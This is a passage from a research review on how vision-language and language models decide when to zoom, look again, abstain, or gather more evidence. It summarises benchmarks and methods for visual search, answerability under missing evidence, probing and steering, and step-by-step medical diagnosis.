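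Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced calls from 1.13 to 0.99 per question and left average accuracy at 68%. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 61.5% on questions where zooming had hurt the original model, but fell from 92.1% to 89.0% on V*. Treating every crop as redundant cut calls to 0.54, averaged over the question types, but accuracy on questions that benefit from zooming fell to 70.7%, compared with 77.2% under the selective penalty.

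### Teaching better zooms

Another approach is to reward the choice of crop. Helm and Gurevych take a crop that led to a correct answer and generate a wrong one near it. The model gets a bonus if the text it wrote next is more likely after its own crop than after the wrong one. In the *contrastive curriculum* of their title, the two crops don't overlap at first. The overlap then grows during training, up to 17.5% of the area they cover together, which makes the comparison harder.

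After further training on harder questions, their model averaged 77.1% on four benchmarks with a single zoom per question, slightly ahead of Mini-o3, which could zoom several times. The original model scored 57.6% and a copy trained without any tool scored 72.6%, so most of the gain had little to do with zooming.

Helm and Gurevych also built a test from grids of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. They knew which cell mattered, so they could check each crop against it. Models whose crops reliably covered the right cell did best, and how tightly the crops fitted mattered much less. A crop that is too wide is therefore safer than one that may miss the target. But on this test, a plain bonus for correct attempts that zoomed in generally worked better than the contrastive reward. After the extra training, the contrastive model was slightly ahead at identifying what a given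 cell showed (85.4% against 84.9%), but still well behind at finding the only muffin in a grid of chihuahuas (67.4% against 74.4%).

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues change the training questions instead. They generate questions about small objects, test the current model on each one with and without the correct crop, and train only on those where the crop raises accuracy by a set amount. On HR-Bench-8K, a benchmark of very large images, the resulting model scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it, so its crops help. It also correctly recognised whether an object was in a crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes.

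However, their comparisons suggest that data selection isn't the main reason for this honesty. A version with neither the data selection nor the bonus for tool-free answers still scored 91.9%, while one that skipped the initial 1,000 worked examples scored 51.9%. Some of those examples show a first zoom that misses the object and a second that finds it, which may teach the model to admit a miss.

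*ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such failures on a larger scale. Its model can zoom up to three times and can answer or abstain at any point. When the model chose a bad crop during data collection, a stronger model continued from there, and the smaller model learned from the repair. In a test where the first crop was deliberately bad, the trained model found the evidence and answered correctly 56.0% of the time, up from 40.7%. It also abstained on 79.7% of questions that no crop could settle, up from 70.3%.

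One version then received further reinforcement learning with a penalty for each zoom. It made fewer unnecessary zooms, but it also zoomed less often when it needed to (83.1% of the time, down from 87.1%), and its abstention rate fell to 59.5%. The penalty may not have caused the drop in abstention, since this stage of training included no unanswerable questions.

### Giving up too soon

All these penalties address models that zoom too much. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that on hard questions models can have the opposite problem and commit too early. They classified 75% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures as cases in which the model gave up or answered before it had enough evidence.

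When the model answers incorrectly during training, the method replaces the answer with a statement that its evidence isn't decisive and forces another zoom. The earlier crops stay in view, so the model can search somewhere new. The model also learns to judge whether to accept an answer, and after training it searches again if it gives "retry" a probability above one half. Accuracy on the hardest VisualProbe questions rose from 42.5% to 66.0%, compared with 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Forcing the ordinary model to use all its turns did not improve its overall score.

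This is consistent with the audit, even though both studies tested the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The audit measured individual crops on V*, where most questions don't need a zoom. Zhao, Wang and Yang found that the model failed most of the time on 55% of VisualProbe questions, even with the tool. A model can zoom needlessly on easy questions and still stop too early on hard ones, so a flat penalty for each zoom would fix the needless zooming but make the early stopping worse.

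### Closed models

The audit covers only open models. In closed models such as o3, Wang and colleagues could not replace individual crops or read the answer probabilities needed to calculate visual evidence gain. Sarch and colleagues did compare two newer closed models with the tools on and off.

| Model and tools | V* | VisualProbe | O3Bench (maps and charts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna, none | 88.5% | 53.8% | 75.7% |
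| GPT-6-luna, tools | 88.0% | 53.8% | 79.4% |
| Sonnet 5, none | 77.0% | 38.1% | 64.1% |
| Sonnet 5, native tools | 88.0% | 46.6% | 73.6% |
| Sonnet 5, zoom tool | 92.1% | 66.0% | 84.9% |

GPT-6-luna gained nothing from its tools on V* or VisualProbe, while Sonnet 5 gained a lot, especially from a dedicated zoom tool. Sonnet 5's large gain suggests that it uses what the crops show, but the comparison doesn't measure how many of its tool calls were necessary. The random-crop test could measure this better, and it requires only control over the images that the tool returns.

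## Vision models shown too little to answer

Zooming in helps only if the image file contains the missing detail. If a wall hides the object, or a video ends before the event in question, zooming in can't reveal the answer. A model that can't get another view should then abstain, or at least say that it is guessing. Vision-language models often state an answer as fact instead.

### A seesaw video that ends too early

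Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested whether models abstain when a video shows too little to answer, using 1,404 pairs of cases built from simulated physics videos. In one pair, both videos show the same seesaw, and the question is which side tips. One video continues until the outcome is visible. The other stops earlier, and the motion is so sensitive to small differences that the frames don't determine what happens next. A model should answer for the first video and abstain on the second.

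The benchmark has 500 pairs of this *chaotic* kind, with seesaws, tumbling dice and two games in which objects fall into slots. In another 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in one of the videos. The remaining 702 pairs use the same video twice and change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

Three language models judge the written responses without seeing the videos. A response that expresses doubt but still picks a side counts as an answer.

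The score for a set of pairs is

score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)

Accuracy is the share of answerable cases the model gets right. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable cases on which it abstains, and false abstention is the share of answerable cases on which it abstains. On the pairs with a wall, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.9% of the answerable videos correctly. It abstained on 44.1% of the unanswerable videos and 2.6% of the answerable ones, so its score was 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026), or about 0.31.

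A model that always abstains has a rate of 100% for both kinds of abstention, so the difference is zero. A model that never abstains has a rate of 0% for both and also scores zero, even if it answers every answerable question correctly. A model that abstains on a random half of the cases scores zero too. Only a model that abstains more often when the evidence is missing can score above zero.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

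Pramono and colleagues tested sixteen models or settings: six of Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, five of GPT-5, three of Qwen3-VL, and one each of Gemma 4 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video. The standard prompt tells the model that it is part of a robot and asks for a brief analysis and a final answer. A second version adds that the model should reply "I don't know" rather than guess if the evidence is insufficient.

| Model | Correct abstention, standard prompt | With the instruction | Score, standard prompt | With the instruction |
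|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 38% | 66% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 9% | 57% | 0.057 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% | 46% | 0.079 | 0.101 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best without the instruction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning budget scored best with it, at 0.568. The instruction had little downside for most models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's false abstentions rose from 1.5% to 4.2%, and its accuracy stayed at 72%. Gemma 4 was an exception, as its false abstentions rose from 2.8% to 25.6%.

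The standard prompt partly explains the low scores, because it asks for a final answer and gives no reason to prefer abstaining to guessing. But Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and in 87% to 99% of them the model described things that the video didn't show, rather than openly guessing. A robot that acts on such an answer has no warning that it is acting on a guess.

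### Impossible questions and missing evidence

Models are better at detecting that a question makes no sense than that a video lacks the answer. A model can reject a question about the weight of a colour from the words alone, but rejecting the question about the seesaw requires comparing it with the frames.

Pramono and colleagues put the typical gap at about four to one, and the largest at 197 to one, for GPT-5 Medium on the chaotic pairs. These ratios come from a single early run, and GPT-5 Medium's is so large because the model abstained on only 0.1% of the shortened videos. When three later runs are averaged, some gaps are much narrower and others much wider. GPT-5 Medium's later scores imply abstention rates of roughly 6% for shortened videos and 14% for impossible questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate for shortened videos rose from 24.5% to 42.7%, while its rate for impossible questions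 stayed near 70%. But the early gap of six to one for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B grew much wider, with later scores of 0.010 on the shortened videos and 0.440 on the impossible questions. The companies may have changed some of the models between runs, since the names used to access them don't refer to fixed versions.

The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. In the later runs with the wall videos, 12 of the 14 Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5 settings abstained more often when the question itself was flawed than when the wall hid the outcome.

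Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects on abstention. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly 49% of the time with reasoning on and 34% with it off. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B abstained correctly only 29% of the time, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. In about 24% of the reasoning version's unsupported answers, the reasoning contained doubts that the final answer left out. Pramono and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident reasoning without penalising speculation, but they did not test this.

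### Reading answerability from inside the model

As a model processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers while the model stays unchanged. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states to tell unanswerable cases from answerable ones. They trained each probe on one set of pairs and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning to recognise walls.

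The researchers measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe gives a random unanswerable case a higher score than a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Across twelve combinations of training and test sets, the results ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they chose the best layer for each combination after seeing the test results.

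The probes did about as well when the researchers kept only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway and their answerable counterparts. The hidden states therefore contained information about answerability even when the response did not reflect it.

To find out whether this information can affect the response, the researchers changed it. They averaged the hidden states for the unanswerable cases in one set, subtracted the average for the answerable ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction v. While the model responded to cases from a different set, they replaced its hidden state h with

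h + αv

A positive α makes the state more like those for unanswerable cases, and a negative α does the reverse. This is called *steering*. The table shows how often each model abstained before and after steering at strength 10, using directions the researchers extracted without the "I don't know" instruction.

| Model | Answerable, standard prompt | Answerable, with the instruction | Unanswerable, with the instruction |
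|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

In Qwen, steering towards abstention worked only when the prompt allowed the model to abstain. Pramono and colleagues conclude that this permission lets an existing signal of missing evidence reach the output, rather than teaching the model to detect that evidence is missing. Their explanation fits Gemma only partly and LLaVA not at all, since steering LLaVA worked equally well whether or not the prompt allowed abstention.

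### Does the model know that the evidence is insufficient?

In a weak sense, vision models can know that they have been shown too little to answer. Their hidden states contain this information, and changing it can change whether the model abstains. An agent that knows this in a stronger sense uses it when deciding what to do and can say what is missing. The experiments give much less support for knowledge in the stronger sense.

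The probes may also be detecting something that often accompanies missing evidence rather than the missing evidence itself. If missing evidence had one general signal, the directions from all four sets of pairs should be similar. In Qwen, three are loosely related, but the direction from the shortened chaotic videos is almost at right angles to the others. When the researchers used directions from the chaotic sets on other kinds of pairs, the model abstained on 15% of answerable cases, compared with 75% for directions from the wall sets.

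Abstaining doesn't prove that a model has recognized a lack of evidence, either. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked InternVL3-8B questions it couldn't answer from the images provided. It refused 26.6% of them without any instruction, 65.5% when told to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence, and 57.5% when told only to refuse requests that "should not be answered". The second instruction doesn't mention evidence, so most of the increase could come from a greater willingness to refuse. They also steered models towards refusal, but caution that successful steering doesn't show that an unmodified model relies on the same direction.

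*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found a similar gap with ordinary photographs. When eight open models were asked to answer questions, they abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether each question was answerable, they correctly identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones. For three closed models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%, but those models also called nearly a third of the answerable questions unanswerable.

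He and Chen also checked whether models gave the right reason for abstaining. One earlier method uses a probe to decide when a small model should abstain. It decided correctly 81% of the time, but its full responses were acceptable only 26% of the time, partly because the model could abstain correctly and then misstate what was missing.

### Hidden objects and misleading views

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied questions about objects in 240 simulated rooms. In some views, furniture hid at least 95% of an object, and the correct response to a question about its size or position was "Cannot determine". In others, two similar objects were visible, but the camera was closer to one, so the picture gave a false impression of which was larger.

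| Model | Correct when answerable, some views partly blocked | "Cannot determine" when hidden | Misled by perspective | Picked the best of five views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 35.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 63.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 57.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 68.4% | 50.3% |
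| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 65.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 55.2% | 20.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 65.7% | 18.5% |

GPT-5-mini and InternVL3-8B hardly ever chose "cannot determine", even when the object was hidden. That option was always available, so permission to abstain isn't enough. Models abstained more as less of the object was visible, but the effect was weak and varied from model to model. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check visibility before answering raised its correct abstentions from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%.

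GPT-5.4 was good at choosing a better view when asked to. In a harder test, it saw a misleading view and could either answer or abstain and choose another. It succeeded only 28.5% of the time, mainly because it often didn't notice that it needed another view and abstained on just 16.7% of the misleading ones. When it did abstain, the figures imply it chose the right view about three-quarters of the time.

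The misleading views also show that models sometimes lack the information they need to answer, rather than failing to use it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes could easily detect which object looked larger but did little better than chance at detecting which was actually larger. Giving a model a second view raised its correct answers from 25% to 51%. A depth map of the original view raised them only to 33% and also increased the share of answers that followed the false impression.

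### Questions with no image at all

Some models don't point out that images are missing entirely, which should be much easier to notice. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) sent four models 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs but left out the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never pointed out that they needed the images. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether two views were consistent and 293 of 300 about which objects were closer together, but only 21 of 700 about how many objects there were.

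Gemma's inconsistency may come from the prompts. All of them required a fixed format, but only the counting prompt also banned explanations. Closed models vary too. *JMed48k* (2026) found that when the images were missing from Japanese medical exam questions, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes declined to answer and the other models almost never did.

Newer models still often answer when they have been shown too little. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten video models with 1,721 questions about real recordings. On the unanswerable questions, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of the time with the video and only 5.2% without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's refusal rate also fell without the video, from 39.4% to 15.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, however, refused more often without the video (42.6%) than with it (26.5%).

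Accuracy alone can hide the fact that a model was shown too little to answer. In the navigation test from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Garg et al., 2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions with the images removed. At least one model was right on 2,190 of them. Luck could explain most of this on the multiple-choice questions, where at least one model was right 61% of the time and at least one of five random guessers would be right 70% of the time. Luck is a weaker explanation for the open-ended questions, where at least one model was right 17.5% of the time.

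### Training models to abstain

He and Chen's remedy, Rep2Act, makes the model write a decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its reasoning and answer. The method averages two estimates of the probability of A, one from a small classifier applied to the model's hidden states and the other from the probabilities the model gives to the letters A and U. It abstains if the average is below 0.5.

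Training widens the gap between the scores of the right and wrong letters. It also makes the correct explanation more likely after the right letter than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't write U and then answer anyway. On 300 test questions, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model.

The gains were much smaller on questions from other sources. The 3B model improved from 53.3% to 56.8% on the TUBench benchmark and from 50.6% to 55.4% on the UNK-VQA benchmark. The AUROC of its decision was 0.93 on He and Chen's own test and below 0.58 on the other two. Much of what the model learned therefore seems specific to one kind of question.

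Training a model only to refuse can also make it refuse when a video contains useful clues. In one of Zhang, Liu and colleagues' videos, a worker scrapes the floor next to a finished section, and the question is what work comes next. The video doesn't show it, but the finished section suggests an answer, so the best response is a guess labeled as a guess. After conventional refusal training, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 91.6% of such questions when the prompt allowed answers, guesses and refusals. It also refused 15.7% of the questions it could have answered. When the training examples included guesses, it guessed appropriately 40.4% of the time, up from 1.6%, and refused only 2.1% of the answerable questions.

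### Steering a few features

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer the model while it reads the prompt, without changing its weights. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On a separate set of questions, they look for features that are more active when the model correctly abstains and features that are more active when it correctly answers. They then strengthen three abstention features and weaken three answering features. They steer more strongly when the abstention features are already active, which limits unnecessary refusals.

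They tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B on UNK-VQA with "Unanswerable" as one of the options.

| Method | Correct when answerable | Abstains when unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt urging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Best confidence threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Steering without the dictionary | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

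The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either rate is low. Feature steering does best by a small margin, and the dictionary adds only half a point to ordinary steering.

Hasanov and colleagues also tested pairs of questions in which the model had to answer one and abstain on the other. When the unanswerable question didn't fit the image, steering raised the share of pairs with both right from 53.4% to 57.6%. When the only problem was that the list lacked the correct option, steering got both right in 30.2% of pairs, well below the 41.3% from a confidence threshold. In those cases the image contains the answer, and the model has to detect that none of the options matches it. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention.

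### Looking again before abstaining

When a model can easily take another look, abstaining at once can be wasteful. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a model respond to a claim such as "there is a cup in the image" by asserting it, abstaining, or looking again within a limited budget. Their method also limits how many of the asserted claims are wrong.

The score of a claim is

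s = ℓ(image) − ℓ(black image)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of the claim. A high score means that the image makes the claim much more likely. If the score falls in a borderline band, the model examines five enlarged crops and keeps the highest score. It then asserts the claim if the score reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains.

To choose τ, the researchers run the whole procedure on claims whose truth they know. For each candidate threshold, they count the asserted claims and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. They use the lowest threshold whose limit is at most a chosen level α. This guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true error rate among asserted claims is at most α. Xu and colleagues set δ to 10%.

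The guarantee requires the known claims and future ones to be independent draws from the same source, which is why the main test uses one claim per image. The researchers must also fix the candidate thresholds and the rules for looking again before they see the known claims. The rules can still let the model look, judge the result and decide whether to look again, as long as each decision depends only on the claim in question.

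Every extra candidate makes the guarantee harder to achieve, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. With 17 candidate thresholds and α at 10%, a threshold that leads to no errors must still cover at least 49 known claims to pass. If the method also chooses among seven borderline bands, there are 119 combinations, and the minimum rises to 68 claims.

| Error limit α | Claims asserted without further looks | With further looks |
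|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

These results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 claims, with about two extra looks per claim. The method with further looks does worse at the 5% limit because choosing among more combinations requires a stricter correction. With an equally strict correction, the method without further looks asserts only 4% of claims. The guaranteed version also stayed within its error limits on Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.

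Setting the threshold without crops and then adding crops in use lets more false claims pass, because an extra crop can raise a claim's score but never lower it. This shortcut passed 60% of claims at the 10% limit, but exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of the data.

Xu and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,563 images and checked whether one object from each description was in the image. The object was absent 20.6% of the time. At the 10% limit, the model could assert 34% of these claims with further looks and 24% without. At the 5% limit, it couldn't assert any, even with further looks.

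The guarantee covers the average over all asserted claims, so one kind of claim can have a much higher error rate than another. It may also fail if the kind of image changes. The score measures how much a claim depends on the image, and *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the image contains enough evidence.

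## Language models that diagnose patients step by step

A physician can nearly always ask another question or order another test. Ordinary medical exam questions present all the findings at once, so they don't test decisions about what to observe next or when to stop. Since 2025, several research groups have tested language models on cases that unfold step by step.

### Paying for each test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The agent, a model or a physician, starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order specific tests, or give a diagnosis, which ends the case.

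A second language model, the *Gatekeeper*, has the full case file and releases only the findings that the agent requests. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If the agent orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the agent was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none of them disclosed the diagnosis.

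Each visit costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions until the agent orders a test. The benchmark prices tests from the 2023 price list of a large US health system. A third model compares the agent's diagnosis with the published one and accepts the agent's if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

The team also built MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks questions, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis if its certainty is above a threshold. In a budgeted version,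 the panel also sees estimated prices and can cancel tests.

| Agent | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians' score is hard to compare with the models'. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other outside resources, because the cases are published online. All were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the models did better on those 56 than on the rest.

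Comparing o3 on its own with o3 in the budgeted panel is more informative about gathering evidence, because the underlying model is the same. The panel was slightly more accurate at less than a third of the cost. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel (in its version without a budget) considered early on that he might have swallowed something in the hospital and asked him about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795. Nori and colleagues observed that o3 alone tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diagnoses it was already considering, rather than those that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money.

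Combining several panels instead of using a single panel with a budget raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost by $4,788 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm from a missed diagnosis, to which the benchmark doesn't assign a dollar value. The benchmark also has no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often an agent that keeps testing diagnoses a healthy person with a disease.

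### Models that stop asking

The benchmark records what an agent spent, but not which available evidence it never requested. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) measured these omissions in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They used OncoRounds, a set of 20 complex cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training.

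Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital workup, and a final stage when genetic and other detailed laboratory results become available. At each turn, the model either requests one item or commits to a diagnosis and treatment plan for that round. Its overall score is the average of its scores for the diagnosis, the alternative diagnoses it considered, and the treatment.

The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

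| | Outpatient visit | Hospital workup | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available items obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

The models made fewer requests in the second round than in the first, which is probably harmless because they still obtained the same share of what was available. In the final round, they left about three-quarters of the available information unseen, including genetic results that determine the treatment.

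Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is failing to seek information, rather than a lack of medical knowledge. But a better model may both request more information and understand it better. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored higher than GPT-OSS 120B (59.0% versus 56.4%) despite making fewer requests per round (3.0 versus 5.5). A direct test would give the models the items they didn't request and count how many diagnoses changed.

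The study also followed 630 pairs of a model and a case from the first round to the last. The first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right in 323 pairs, and in 212 of those (66%) the final one was too. Braitsch and colleagues attribute this to *anchoring*, in which a first impression persists despite later evidence. However, of the 307 first diagnoses that were right, 156 (51%) were no longer fully right at the end. Pairs that started with a right diagnosis still ended with one more often than the rest did (49% versus 34%), but some of that gap must come from differences in how hard the cases are.

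Most of the diagnoses that got worse did so because the standard for a full answer rose. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, was a full answer in the first round. By the last round, the disease had become acute myeloid leukaemia, and a full answer had to include its subtype, chromosome changes and risk category. Several models correctly changed their diagnosis to leukaemia but got only partial credit because they stopped before specifying the details that treatment depends on.

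Models varied widely in how often they corrected a poor first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its poor first diagnoses, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

These failures were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. A grading model rated 91% of the reasoning traces as high quality and found errors in 9%. The most common errors were settling for the first plausible explanation, premature closure and anchoring. The grader didn't count an incomplete workup as a reasoning error, so a model could get a high grade for a well-argued conclusion based on a quarter of the evidence.

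### The point at which the evidence is enough

In OncoRounds, a poor diagnosis can come from requesting the wrong item or from stopping too soon. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, isolated the second problem by letting the model decide when to answer but not which evidence it sees. Their benchmark, MedEVM, has 1,050 cases from published case reports. The model receives a list of ten possible diagnoses and then one piece of evidence per turn, in the order of the original report. After each piece, it either waits or gives a final answer. If it never answers, it fails the case.

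The *sufficiency boundary* is the first piece of evidence at which everything seen so far rules out all nine wrong diagnoses. If C(t) is the set of diagnoses compatible with the first t pieces and y* is the correct diagnosis, the boundary is

t* = min { t : C(t) = {y*} }

Before this point the diagnosis is underdetermined, even if one candidate is already much likelier than the rest.

In one case, a 56-year-old man has gradually lost hearing in his right ear, on which he had surgery 21 years earlier. His eardrum is thick and partly drawn inwards. Surgeons open the middle ear and find clay-like material in thick brown fluid. After eight pieces of evidence, more than one diagnosis is still possible. The ninth, a tissue sample containing branching fungal threads, leaves only one diagnosis, a fungus ball.

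Three models from different companies marked the boundary in each case, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three chose the same piece of evidence. A fourth model then had to confirm the choice three times. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurately annotated. On average, the boundary comes at piece 21 of 26. Requiring agreement probably favours cases with one obviously decisive finding, such as a biopsy, so the boundary may be harder to locate in ordinary practice.

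The evidence in MedEVM is free, so by Good's theorem the only benefit of answering early, for an agent that updates correctly, is avoiding the risk of running out of evidence. The instructions don't mention that risk or how many pieces of evidence to expect. They tell the model to answer as soon as only one diagnosis is left.

| Model | Before the boundary | At the boundary | After it | Never | Before it, with reasoning |
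|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 17.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 37.0% | 9.6% | 18.1% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 42.7% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% | 97.3% |
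| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8% | 43.7% | 6.8% | 33.7% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 30.9% | Not tested |

Every model answered at the boundary in fewer than half of the cases. Most models did considerably better when answers up to two pieces early or late counted as on time, but Qwen3-8B still answered too early in 96% of cases.

Letting the models reason before each decision made them answer early far more often. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from answering early in a quarter of cases to nearly all of them, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy also fell in five of the other six models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which had already been answering early almost every time.

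The experiment doesn't establish why reasoning has this effect. Feng and colleagues measured the Qwen models' probabilities after the models had written out their reasoning. The models gave nearly all of the probability to their top diagnosis, although it was usually wrong. But the written reasoning may already have named a diagnosis, so the high probability may reflect consistency with that text more than how strong the model found the evidence. None of the seven models in this comparison was a leading closed model.

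### The same evidence in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the diagnosis. To check whether it affected the models' diagnoses, Feng and colleagues shuffled the evidence that came before the boundary and left the rest in place. In 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, the model either gave a different diagnosis or gave an answer in only one of the two orders.

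Much of the change came from early stopping. A model that answers after six pieces of evidence will have seen a different six if the order changes. When a model reached the boundary in both orders, it had seen the same evidence, and its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly the same. Its final outcomes also differed much less often, in 6% to 21% of these cases for every model except Qwen3-8B, which rarely got that far. Order may not explain all of the remaining differences, because just reassigning the letters A to J among the diagnoses changed 10% to 29% of outcomes across all cases.

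Anchoring shows up more clearly in another experiment. For 318 cases, the researchers added a misleading finding near the start that supported a particular wrong diagnosis either weakly or strongly. Eight of the nine models submitted that diagnosis 22 to 35 percentage points more often with the strong version than with the weak one. Some of this is a reasonable response to stronger evidence. But after all the original evidence had arrived, the models still gave the wrong diagnosis 4 to 13 points more probability if they had seen the strong version. By then the evidence had ruled that diagnosis out, so the difference should have disappeared.

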